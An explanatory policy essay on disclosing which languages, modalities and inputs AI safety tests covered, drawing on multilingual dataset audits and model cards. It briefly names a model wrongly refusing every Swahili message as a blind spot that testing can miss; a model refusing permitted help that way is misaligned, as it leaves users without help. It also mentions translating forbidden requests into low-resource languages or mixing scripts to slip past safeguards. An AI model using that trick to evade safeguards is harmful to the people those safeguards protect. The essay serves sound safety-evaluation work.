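# Stating which languages, modalities and inputs AI safety testing covered

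## What a statement of tested coverage says

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it behaves safely, for instance whether it refuses to help plan an attack or how it answers a user who mentions suicide. They publish the results in a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, evaluation and limits, or in a system card, a longer document on the risks, safety tests and safeguards of a model or product. People then use the models in many languages and several modalities (forms of input and output such as text, speech, images, video and actions through software tools), but the tests often cover only some of these. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 23 recent model releases and found multilingual safety results in only four. A coverage statement is a published or filed account of which languages, modalities and kinds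 of input a developer's safety tests covered and which they did not. Whether regulators should require one is an open policy question.

Suppose a developer claims that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" after testing it on 1,000 prompts, 980 in English and 20 in Swahili. The model refused every English prompt and half of the Swahili ones, or 990 in total, so the claim is true. But a company in Nairobi that wants a chatbot for Swahili-speaking customers would see 99% when the relevant figure is 50%. Even that 50% is a rough estimate, because with only 20 prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

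The reader also cannot tell from a bare percentage whether the testers typed or spoke the requests, or whether each test was a single message or a long conversation in which the user kept pushing. It is also unclear whether the model had safety instructions in its system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of a conversation. A model can behave differently in each setting. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as its predecessor over several turns. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behavior.

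A statement of tested coverage should also include who wrote the prompts. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited multilingual safety datasets one language at a time, for Hausa, Swahili and French. Their unit was the slice, the part of a dataset in one language, which has its own size, origin and quality. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a low-resource language (one with little digital text and few datasets), checked by a single person. In one case, the same translation process produced a Swahili slice that comfortably met its makers' quality threshold and a Hausa slice that fell below it.

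A coverage statement for the invented claim might read:

> We tested the model on 1,000 typed requests, each a single message with no system prompt. Staff wrote 980 of them in American English, and the model refused all of these. The other 20 were machine translations into Swahili, which one Kenyan speaker checked, and the model refused 10. A second language model graded the answers. We did not test other languages, speech, images, longer conversations or tool use.

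The statement does not make the model any safer, but the company in Nairobi now knows to run its own tests or look elsewhere.

### Producible, supported, tested, passed

Four lists of languages are easy to confuse. The longest is usually the list of languages a model can produce, which it picks up from its training text whether or not anyone planned it. Supported languages are those in which the developer says people can use the model, and there can be far fewer of them. According to Meta's model card for the Llama 4 models of April 2025, *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, the pre-training data included 200 languages, but Meta supported only 12 and declared use in any other language out of scope. Developers may adapt the models to further languages, but Meta makes them responsible for doing so safely.

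A model can support a language without having been safety-tested in it. Google released its Gemma 3 models in 2025 with support for over 140 languages. Google's model card, *gemma-3-270m*, states in one sentence below the safety results that the evaluations included only English prompts. That sentence is a short coverage statement, and without it a reader could easily have taken "minimal policy violations" to apply to all the supported languages.

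Testing a model in a language does not mean that the model passed. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) took harmlessness scores that another team had published for ten languages and added each model's worst score. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, averaged 69.3, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. "We tested in ten languages" would have been true of Vicuna despite its Bengali score. Ranking the models by worst score also changed the order at the top, because ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1). These models are old and their scores are no guide to current ones, but an average can still hide a low score in one language.

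To say that a model "passed", a developer also has to choose a threshold, which it should state, and test a slice large enough to show that the model met it. If the invented model had refused all 20 Swahili prompts, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The tested languages may also include some that the developer does not support. A developer may have good reason to test in these, since someone trying to get around the safeguards will use whatever language works. Yong and colleagues observe that multilingual red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior) is mostly limited to the languages developers fine-tuned their models on.

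The same distinctions apply to modalities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the 2026 model card for the Gemma 4 family, lists five models, three of which accept audio. Its safety results mention text and image prompts, across all model sizes, but not audio. A reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the testers skipped audio or tested it and left out the result.

An input distribution is the mix of inputs a system receives, including topic, style, conversation length and context. Nobody can list everything users will type into a chatbot, which accepts nearly any text, so a statement about inputs has to pick a few dimensions and give limits for them. Meta did this for one dimension when it disclosed that it had tested Llama 4's image understanding with up to five images at a time, and told developers who want to use more to do additional testing. That limit concerns ability more than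 safety, but a safety limit could take the same form.

### Documents that could carry the statement

Four kinds of document could hold a coverage statement. They have different readers, and two of them exist mainly because of regulation.

| Document | What it describes | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model: purpose, evaluation, limits | Developers choosing a model, researchers, the interested public |
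| System card | A model or product together with its risks, safety tests and safeguards | Safety researchers, journalists, corporate buyers, policymakers |
| Technical documentation | The design and testing of a regulated product, in a file that the provider keeps for the authorities | Regulators, and outside bodies that assess whether a product meets the legal requirements |
| Instructions for use | What those who deploy a regulated product need to know to use it properly | The deploying organization, such as a hospital or an employer |

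Where a coverage statement appears affects who sees it. A regulator with a complete technical file may know that nobody tested a product in Romanian, while the hospital that uses it with Romanian patients does not. A public model card reaches more people, but it may describe something other than the product they use. A coverage statement therefore has to identify the model or system tested, as well as the test. Google DeepMind ran its Gemma 4 safety tests without safety filters, to see how the model itself behaves, while Meta evaluated systems in which Llama Guard 3, a separate filtering model, screened both the prompts and the answers. Both choices are defensible, but the results are not comparable, and a filter may well have language gaps of its own.

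The model card is also an imperfect format for stating coverage. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for evaluation results, notes that the original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing of generative models, adds that the format does not require developers to disclose which families of prompts they used. A developer can therefore fill in every field and still tell the reader little about what the 99% claim covers.

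### Where the idea comes from

The demand that researchers disclose what they tested on predates today's chatbots and began in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In 2009 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that researchers who work only on English cannot know whether their methods suit language in general. In a 2011 list of dos and don'ts, Bender told researchers to name the language they study even when it is English, because leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence." The advice, shortened to "always name the language you're working on," caught on only in 2019, when several researchers independently began calling it the Bender Rule. Bender recounts this history in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, published in The Gradient.

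Naming the language studied takes only a few words, yet many papers don't do it. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel and colleagues, 2022) found that 30 to 40% of articles at ACL, a leading conference in the field, did not follow the rule of naming the language, and that this share had been fairly stable over time. Safety research does no better. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and set aside those unrelated to safety. Of the English-only safety papers, 50.6% never named the language, while every paper on another language or on several languages did. The omission comes from treating English as the default, so a voluntary norm is weakest for English-only work, where readers are most likely to overgeneralize.

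Bender regarded the rule as a bare minimum. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) goes further and proposes a structured description of every dataset that researchers use to train or test a system. The idea comes from psychology and medicine, where journals expect standard information about the people in a study. A data statement explains why the researchers chose the texts and identifies the language variety with a standard code and a description in prose. The code "yue-Hant-HK", for example, marks Cantonese in traditional characters as people write it in Hong Kong. The statement describes the speakers and the annotators (the people who labeled the data) by characteristics such as age, gender and native language. It also covers the situation, including whether the language is spoken, signed or written and whether it is spontaneous or scripted, along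 with the genre, the topic and the quality of any recording. The full version belongs in the dataset's documentation, and papers that use the dataset include a summary of 60 to 100 words. The invented statement about the 1,000 prompts is just under 60 words. A second version of the scheme appeared in 2021, and Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) gives further guidance.

Two points in Bender and Friedman's proposal also apply to safety claims. The first is that training data affect how a system works, while test data affect what anyone can measure about it. A model may be safe in Hausa, but a test set without Hausa cannot show it. The second is that researchers should examine how well the data fit their purpose, report the limits, and say when a fact about the data is unavailable. The proposal does not require a perfect fit.

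Model cards apply the same idea to models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model, with nine sections. Several of these sections together state what testing covered. Under "factors", developers list the conditions that could foreseeably change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or microphone, and the lighting. They also list the factors for which they report results, and explain any difference between the two lists. Under "evaluation data", they identify the test sets and explain why they chose them. They report results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. There is also a field for out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modeled on the warning labels on food and toys. An entry might be "not for use on text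 examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's developers knew that skin type, camera and lighting could matter, but the public dataset they used had labels only for apparent age and gender. The card reports results for those two and lists race, skin type, camera and lighting among the gaps. Of the faces that the program marked as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed.

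The intended readers included engineers, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek redress. Mitchell and colleagues cautioned that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing to accompany the cards.

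Lawmakers who take up the idea could require a detailed coverage statement, slice by slice, that lists the untested languages and conditions. They could instead require a short notice of the main gaps, or nothing, if they think the burden of providing the detail outweighs its value or that the detail helps the wrong people. Or they could decide that disclosure is too weak a duty and require more, such as safety tests in every supported language, with a minimum result that a model has to reach before release.

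## The case for stating coverage language by language and condition by condition

Supporters of a detailed coverage statement start from the rule that a claim about a language should rest on tests in that language. Onuoha and colleagues addressed this rule to model developers in August 2026. They argue that a developer who cites an evaluation "across 14 languages" should not use it as evidence about any one language without describing the part of the evaluation that covered it.

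Uppadhyay and colleagues made a similar demand in October in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Besides auditing model releases, they surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard sets of test items), which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Only about 25 pairings of a dataset with a language covered safety or toxicity, and nearly all of those were in languages with plenty of data. They call for a standard multilingual evaluation card on which developers would have to disclose their datasets for each language. The card would cover evaluation in general, not only safety, and would also have to account for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test items in training. A model that has seen an English test can score too well on a translation of it.

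Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that governments should encourage developers to report which languages a model supports and how it performs in each. A government that knows a developer supports its language can then run its own tests. They add that people who aren't trying to get around safeguards can still come to harm because they write in a language the safeguards handle badly. The team works at Cohere, which builds multilingual models and might well benefit if models were compared by language, but the argument does not depend on their affiliation.

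### What an overall figure hides

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 English prompts and 200 prompts in another language, and the model handles 99.5% of the English prompts and 80% of the others safely. That is 9,950 plus 160 safe answers, or 10,110 out of 10,200, so the developer can truthfully report that the model handled 99.1% of prompts safely. The second language made up 2% of the prompts but 40 of the 90 failures. If the model had failed all 200, the overall figure would still have been 97.5%.

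The overall figure is a weighted average, in which each slice counts in proportion to its number of prompts:

overall rate = (10,000 × 99.5% + 200 × 80%) ÷ 10,200

The weights in the overall figure reflect how many prompts the developer had in each language, which may be unrelated to who uses the model. If all of a company's customers write in the second language, the right weight for that language is 100%. The developer could also raise the overall figure to almost 99.5% without changing the model, by running another 90,000 English prompts with the same success rate.

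Giving both languages equal weight produces 89.75%, which is too low for English speakers and too high for everyone else. Yong and colleagues met the same problem with Vicuna's low score in Bengali. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found it a recurring pattern that overall scores obscure differences between languages. They recommend reporting each language separately. (Mustafa also mentored the Onuoha team, so the two reviews are not fully independent.)

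Pooling results can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions of use. If a developer combines results from 10,000 typed prompts and 200 spoken ones, the overall score can hide a weakness in speech. Combining single messages with a few long conversations can hide a weakness in long conversations. *EvalCards* includes a field for modalities in its template because readers need to know, for example, whether a result for a model that accepts text and images involved both or text alone.

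Coverage also depends on which languages were tested in which conditions. A developer that supports ten languages and four modalities has 40 combinations to test. If it tests all ten languages in text, but the other three modalities only in English, it covers 13 of the 40. The statement "We tested ten languages and four modalities" would be true even though nobody had tested, for example, spoken Swahili. Public test sets do little to fill such gaps, since 34 of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed are text only. The three exceptions include one on toxic speech in 30 languages and one that combines images with text in ten.

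### How many prompts a claim needs

Separate results help only if each language or condition has enough test cases to give a reliable figure. In the example, 160 safe answers out of 200 give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%, which is wide but narrow enough to show that the system does much worse in the second language than in English. Small samples with no failures are more misleading, because a perfect score looks conclusive.

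If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all come back safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 prompts this gives 13.9%, the 14% in the earlier example. A model that fails one request in seven would still pass a test of 20 prompts about one time in twenty. For 300 prompts the result is 1.0%. The result is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a developer who wants to claim fewer than one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure in each language the claim covers.

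These figures assume that the testers drew the prompts independently and at random from all the requests the claim covers. Safety testers rarely do this. They write prompts by hand, borrow them from older test sets or translate them. If 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the test contains 30 independent results, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

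If testers translate a random sample of English prompts into Swahili, the results support a claim about translated English prompts, which may differ from what Swahili speakers write. Peppin and colleagues note that harmful prompts can lose their harmful intent in translation, or stop making sense. A harmless answer to a garbled prompt still counts as safe, so bad translation can make a model look safer than it is.

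A low failure rate on random prompts is weak evidence of how a model will fare against a determined attacker, who will keep trying until something works. Unless a coverage statement describes how the testers obtained the prompts, the reader cannot tell what the confidence interval refers to.

### An audit of 25 slices

Onuoha and colleagues chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with few, moderate and ample resources. They collected 21 named resources on harmful content or on attempts to get around safeguards. One only retests existing prompts, which leaves 20 datasets. Some datasets cover more than one of the three languages, so the audit has 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

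The auditors filled in the same 31-field form for every slice. The fields include how people made the items in that language, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how far the annotators agreed, which harms and scripts the slice covers, how large it is, and whether outsiders can obtain it. The auditors took the answers first from each paper's methods section and tables, then from the online repository, and where possible from the released files.

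The last step revealed problems that a reader of the papers would have missed. TukaBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests in African languages, describes 986 Hausa items but had released only 300. The repository of NaijaOffens, a collection of offensive posts, lists 17,150 labeled tweets in a folder that does not exist. The auditors also corrected their notes on two datasets they had first recorded as native-authored. According to the methods sections, people wrote the items in English and machines translated them.

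#### The same process in two languages

The Hausa and Swahili portions of unequal quality mentioned earlier both come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test in ten African languages for guardian models, which screen the conversations of other models. The team started from English questions that experts in six African countries had written. GPT-5 generated a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and two other models generated dialogues that followed or broke the rules. The team translated everything into the target languages with Google Translate and used an automatic metric to score the translations out of 100. After native speakers of four languages had each checked 20 policy-dialogue pairs, the team set 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

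The Swahili policies averaged 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37. The Hausa dialogues scored 93.31, so the problem was in translating rules rather than in translating Hausa generally. Both languages went through identical steps, so a difference in care between teams does not explain the gap.

Onuoha and colleagues are only partly right when they add that the project kept and released the substandard Hausa data. Abdullahi and colleagues calculated these averages before filtering, then removed every test pair in which either text scored below the threshold. This cut Hausa from 468 test pairs to 278 and left all 435 Swahili pairs. They did not score the training data, so the 1,656 Hausa training items may still include poor translations. Hausa was also not unusual, since six of the ten languages they kept had policy averages below 70.

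Filtering improved the quality of the test pairs but left fewer of them for each language. Nyanja, a language of Malawi, went from 144 test pairs to 39, and with 39 items even a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of about 7%. A careful reader can see this because the paper lists the count for each language, but couldn't learn it from a statement that the test "covers ten African languages".

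#### Agreement between annotators

Only six of the 25 slices have a published figure for how well annotators agreed on labels in that language. Most of these figures are kappa scores, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two Hausa figures were 0.75 and 0.66. The three Swahili figures were 0.55, about 0.55 and 0.13, and the one French figure was 0.47 on a similar scale. Users of the other 19 slices have no direct measure of whether two speakers of the language would label the same text the same way.

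Teams sometimes have a good reason to leave out the agreement figure. Measuring agreement means asking several people to read the same abusive material, and some teams would rather spare them. But omitting the figure still means that the languages with the fewest annotators get the least checking.

#### Which harms the slices cover

The auditors sorted each dataset's labels into six categories of harm and noted where the items came from. "Native" items are ones that people wrote in the language, and "transcreated" items are translations that native speakers adapted to local culture.

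| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, but mainly incitement | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

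No resource in the audit had any self-harm label for Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues regard self-harm and sexual content as the most urgent gaps, because people often refer to both indirectly and a translated prompt is likely to miss the local euphemisms.

#### Where scarcity does not explain the gaps

Only two of the six kinds of gap in the audit grew steadily worse as resources fell from French to Swahili to Hausa: doubts about where the items came from, and difficulty in getting access to them. Agreement was worst in Swahili, at 0.13 in XtremeSpeech, which recruited local fact-checkers and documented their work in unusual detail. Swahili has native data on misinformation, collected around an election, while French has none. A French resource with 25,000 prompts has no human labels of harm.

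Swahili also has more slices than French, but the count is misleading because four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. A model that does well on two of those four has not passed two independent tests.

The auditors conclude that the data depend on resources, but also on what local researchers could build and what they had reason to care about. A regulator that required details only for low-resource languages would therefore miss some of the gaps.

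#### Limits of the audit

One person assessed each slice, and the team admits that it did not measure its own reliability, even though it faults datasets for the same omission. Three languages are a small sample, and some researchers class Swahili as low-resource. The team found datasets mainly by following citations and expects to have missed some. It also sorted the harm labels without asking native speakers to check them. The findings will also become outdated as new datasets appear. *AfriGuard* (2026), on safety and refusals in African languages, came out two months after the audit.

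A more important limit for the policy question is that the audit covers public datasets, not developers' private tests. A developer may have a better Hausa test set than any of these, or none, and outsiders cannot know which unless the developer discloses it. The audit shows that "we used a multilingual dataset" is weak evidence about any one language, but not how often developers rely on such evidence.

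#### What the auditors recommend

Most of the eleven recommendations are for people who make datasets. They should publish a table with one row per language, describe precisely where the items came from, and report agreement for each language or explain why they did not. Before publication they should check that the released files match the paper. They should also state the license and trace any reused material to its source.

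Developers should also treat multi-turn conversations as a separate requirement with its own data, and give priority to self-harm and sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that conferences and journals require the per-language table with every submission that claims multilingual coverage. They also ask funders to pay for natively written conversations in the languages with the largest gaps.

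### A model coverage statement

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is a precedent from another field for this kind of detail. It includes a template for each test, where the developer states how many items it used and, if it used a subset, how it chose them. The template also has space for the model that graded the answers, a confidence interval and a sample item.

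*EvalCards* adds the languages tested, with script tags where needed. Its card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and distinguishes simplified from traditional Chinese. But the card has no safety results, and its language list applies to the card as a whole. A hurried reader could take the list as evidence of safety testing in 63 languages. A coverage statement therefore has to give the language for each result.

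A statement for one invented claim, that a model "does not encourage self-harm or give instructions for it", might look like this:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Language and script | American English, Latin script | Kenyan Swahili, Latin script |
| Modality | Typed text in, text out | Typed text in, text out |
| Type of interaction | One message, no system prompt, no tools | One message, no system prompt, no tools |
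| Harm category | Self-harm: encouragement and instructions | Self-harm: encouragement and instructions |
| Number of items | 2,000 | 300 |
| Origin | Staff and two clinicians wrote all items | Kenyan speakers wrote 180; a translator adapted 120 from English |
| Grading | A model judge graded all answers and agreed with people on 194 of the 200 they checked | The model judge agreed with people on only 129 of 150, so two native speakers graded all 300 |
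| Safe answers | 1,990, or 99.5% | 276, or 92.0% (162 of 180 native items, 114 of 120 adapted ones) |
| 95% interval | 99.1% to 99.7% | 88.4% to 94.6% |

> These results apply to version 2.1 of the model, without external filters. We had not published any of the items before the test. We did not test the other 38 supported languages; Tanzanian Swahili, or Swahili mixed with English; speech, images or video; conversations of more than one message; use with tools or with an operator's system prompt; or harmless questions about self-harm that the model might wrongly refuse.

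The intervals are calculated as if the items were a random sample of such requests. The items were written by hand, so readers should assume at least as much uncertainty as the intervals show. The combined result would have been 98.5%.

The two kinds of Swahili item are worth separating because the model handled 90% of the native ones safely and 95% of the adapted ones. The samples are small enough that the difference could be chance, but a Kenyan clinic would have reason to use the lower figure.

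The row on grading is there because a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) can be less reliable in some languages than in others. Onuoha and colleagues report that the judge in TukaBench agreed with people on only 69.4% of Hausa answers. A result from such a judge could be far from accurate even if the developer used many prompts.

The last untested condition, wrongful refusal, is easy to forget. A model that refused every Swahili message would score 100% in this table and be useless to someone looking for help. Mustafa and Wu therefore recommend testing for wrongful refusals as well as unsafe answers.

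### Accurate but empty

Like a model card, a coverage statement can be true and complete but almost useless. For example, "Tested in 40 languages" might mean five prompts in each, and "Native review: yes" might mean one person glanced at 20 items.

Onuoha and colleagues describe a subtler version, which they call the conjunction problem. A dataset may cover hate speech in Hausa, and the translations in most of its languages may have met the quality threshold. Neither fact is alarming. The risk arises when the same slice covers few harms, has had little checking, is hard to obtain and is poorly translated, and a reader who meets these facts separately will not notice the combination. Full documentation does not prevent this if it describes the collection only as a whole. XtremeSpeech came with the kind of data statement that Bender and Friedman recommend, but that statement covered four countries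 together, and the low agreement was in the Kenyan slice.

Putting everything about a slice in one column of the form can help, because the reader immediately sees that the Swahili result rests on 300 items, 120 of them adapted from English. The form should also give numbers instead of yes or no, so that "native review: yes" becomes "one speaker checked 20 of 468 items".

The list of untested conditions also needs a fixed reference, because such conditions are endless and a developer could mention only the harmless ones. The obvious reference is every language the developer supports and every modality customers can use. Any combination without a test then appears as a blank.

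None of this, including the counts and confidence intervals, shows whether the prompts resemble what people really write. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that multilingual evaluation can become performative, creating an appearance of inclusion while support stays shallow, and a neatly completed form could add to that appearance. Sample items like those *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for would partly address the problem. A Swahili-speaking nurse who reads ten of the self-harm prompts can probably tell whether patients talk like that.

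## Two objections: that a required statement asks too much, and that it asks too little

The self-harm form has nine rows for each language. To complete it for all 40 languages it supports, the invented developer would have to fill in 360 boxes for a single claim about typed text, and more for every other harm and modality. Critics can object that this is too much work for what readers gain. Others can object that the requirement asks too little, because the developer could honestly fill in the columns for two languages, leave the other 38 blank, and still offer the model in those 38.

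### Too many languages, too few experts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes most of the practical difficulties in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum recommends a good deal of disclosure, but a critic of a strict duty to disclose could find most of their arguments in its brief.

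People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. The Forum concludes that no testing program can fully cover every language and suggests three tiers. Developers would test most thoroughly in priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, available data, and variety of scripts and language families. They would do basic testing in a second set. Low-resource languages would have a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Tests of resistance to attack should cover more languages than other tests, because an attacker can pick a language that few customers use.

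The cost of running the tests is not the main obstacle. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five models with 200 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The 24,000 answers cost an estimated $134.54 in access fees, or about 0.56 cents each. At that price, testing one model with 300 prompts in each of 7,000 languages would cost about $12,000. That is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, though long conversations and tasks with tools would cost far more to test, and no translation program covers all those languages.

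Checking the prompts and answers is harder because it takes people. Kanepajs and colleagues translated their prompts with Google Translate. When they looked at 19 harmful prompts that had been "accepted" in Latvian, they found two had become harmless in translation, which only someone who reads Latvian could have noticed.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers who combine native fluency with expertise in the risk itself. Such people, a Hausa-speaking virologist for example, may be hard to find. The Forum also wants testers to measure uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it, which requires knowing what the person could have found by searching the web in the same language. Export controls may restrict who can read the test questions in which country, so even a qualified tester may not be allowed to see them. The questions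 could also leak through any translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them.

These are stronger reasons against requiring testing in every language than against requiring a statement, since a developer that has not tested Hausa can write "not tested" without hiring anyone. The shortage of experts is also worst in the fields the Forum was writing about. A developer needs a nurse or content moderator who speaks the language, rather than a virologist, to check prompts about self-harm or harassment.

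Still, a duty to disclose would create some pressure to test, because developers would not want to publish a table full of blanks. Supporters would count that pressure as a benefit, but a small developer might respond by dropping languages from its supported list instead of testing them.

#### Testing only in the strongest language

A developer could argue that dangerous capabilities need testing only in the language where the model is most capable, usually English, because a model that cannot help someone build a weapon in English is unlikely to do better in Hausa.

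*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which compares AI agents across languages on everyday tasks, gives the premise some support. Performance was best in English for nearly every combination of agent and capability, though the gaps were sometimes small. On tasks that test adaptability, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.6 in English and averaged 73.0 in the other languages.

But results on everyday tasks may not carry over to weapons tests, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that testing in English always shows the most a model can do. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so an English test may understate what a model can find and pass on.

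The argument does not work for safeguards, which can be weaker in a language where the model is less capable. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 harmful prompts in five other languages. A coverage statement could still include the argument where it is sound. For example, a developer could write that it tested biological knowledge only in English, explain why it expects lower scores in other languages, and report its refusal tests separately for each language.

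### Whether a published gap helps attackers

Someone who wants to misuse a model may read a coverage statement as a list of places to try. The most developed guidance on this problem is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It distinguishes information hazards, where the published facts themselves help someone do harm, from attention hazards, where publication draws attention to a danger. The Forum says developers should share a finding more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe.

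| Information about a test | Who should normally receive it |
|---|---|
| Research question, general method, limitations of the study | The public |
| Models tested, sample tasks, main findings | The public, unless the results make them sensitive |
| Results on public benchmarks | The public |
| Detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat | Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies |
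| Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Those responsible for safeguards, until the developer fixes the weakness or a set time passes, such as 12 months |
| Private test sets | Developers, evaluators and security agencies that need them |

The Forum wrote these guidelines for biology tests and did not mention languages, but they extend to languages fairly easily. A developer that did not test Hausa should say so publicly, because that is a limitation of the study. If it found that the model gave usable weapons instructions in 40% of Hausa conversations, it should keep that result confidential while working on a fix, because an attacker could exploit the weakness.

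Withholding a result because of what it shows can reveal the result. If a developer announces that it tested 40 languages for help with weapons but publishes results for only 39, readers can guess that the test in the fortieth went badly. A regulator could avoid this by treating good and bad results alike. For example, it could keep all weapons results for individual languages out of public documents but always require the list of tested languages.

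A list of 130 untested languages would not narrow an attacker's search much. Translating a forbidden request into a low-resource language is already a well-known trick, and the Forum describes it in its own public brief, along with mixing languages and changing scripts. At the prices Kanepajs and colleagues paid, an attacker could try 200 prompts in a new language for a little over a dollar.

The statement might still help attackers a little. Companies that run models on their own servers can watch for people who repeatedly send harmful requests, so an attacker who needs fewer attempts is less likely to lose the account. A published failure rate for one named language would help an attacker more than a long list of untested languages, modalities and inputs.

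The advice to withhold a weakness until the developer has fixed it assumes that the fix will reach the people using the model. This doesn't hold for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies that others already have. Attackers can probe those copies in private for as long as they like, so secrecy mostly disadvantages the companies building products on the model, which could have added a filter or avoided the affected language if they had known about the weakness.

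Developers already withhold some details to protect their safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) leaves some of the company's chemical and biological safeguards undescribed because disclosing them "would weaken its protections," but it publishes a summary of how often the model refuses. Naming the languages in which testers tried a filter reveals much less than explaining how the filter works.

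### Keeping the public statement short

Kanepajs and colleagues want mandatory assessments of AI safety across languages, but they think it may be premature to require a particular benchmark or score, because no authoritative framework exists. They recommend transparency requirements as a first step, starting with the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. That seems right, because without an agreed method, a legal pass mark would be arbitrary and readers have more need to know which method a developer used.

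The Frontier Model Forum is also closer to the supporters of disclosure than its list of obstacles suggests. It recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by how testers elicited the answers, and it warns against relying on one overall score. It calls for standard disclosure norms under which developers explain their methods and publish aggregate results but keep the test questions private. An aggregate can be a total for one language, since a statement such as "the model answered 276 of 300 Swahili prompts safely" doesn't reveal any of the prompts.

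The Forum presents this as good practice for weapons and cyber testing, not as a legal duty for every safety claim. It therefore disagrees with the supporters more about whether reporting should be required, and for which claims, than about what a useful report contains.

When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Developers lose no marks for omitting material this way. But although the standard has 28 criteria, its summary checklist has no item on language or modality, so a developer could probably score well without disclosing that its tests were only in English.

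A law could combine a public summary, a fuller file for regulators and a right for developers to redact. It would have to require a reason for each redaction, as California does for safety documents from developers of the most advanced models. Otherwise a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. For example, a developer would lose customers if it published a high rate of bad advice to Swahili speakers about self-harm, but publishing that rate would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

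Another objection to detailed statements is their length. The Muse Spark 1.1 report runs to more than 100 pages, and a busy hospital administrator is unlikely to find a language table near the end. But a detailed statement can be short. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard was adjusted after feedback from AI companies and outside evaluators, to spare developers' safety teams unnecessary work. Sample answers written for it showed that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

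A coverage statement could begin with one sentence, like Google's note that its Gemma 3 safety evaluations included only English prompts, followed by the table. But if the public gets only the short version, the full version helps nobody unless the regulator reads it and acts on the gaps.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

The company in Nairobi may read that the model refused only half of the harmful Swahili prompts and still use the model, because the company has no budget for testing and no better model exists. Its customers will probably never see the statement. The developer has been honest, but the risk now falls on the company and its customers, who can do less about it than the developer can.

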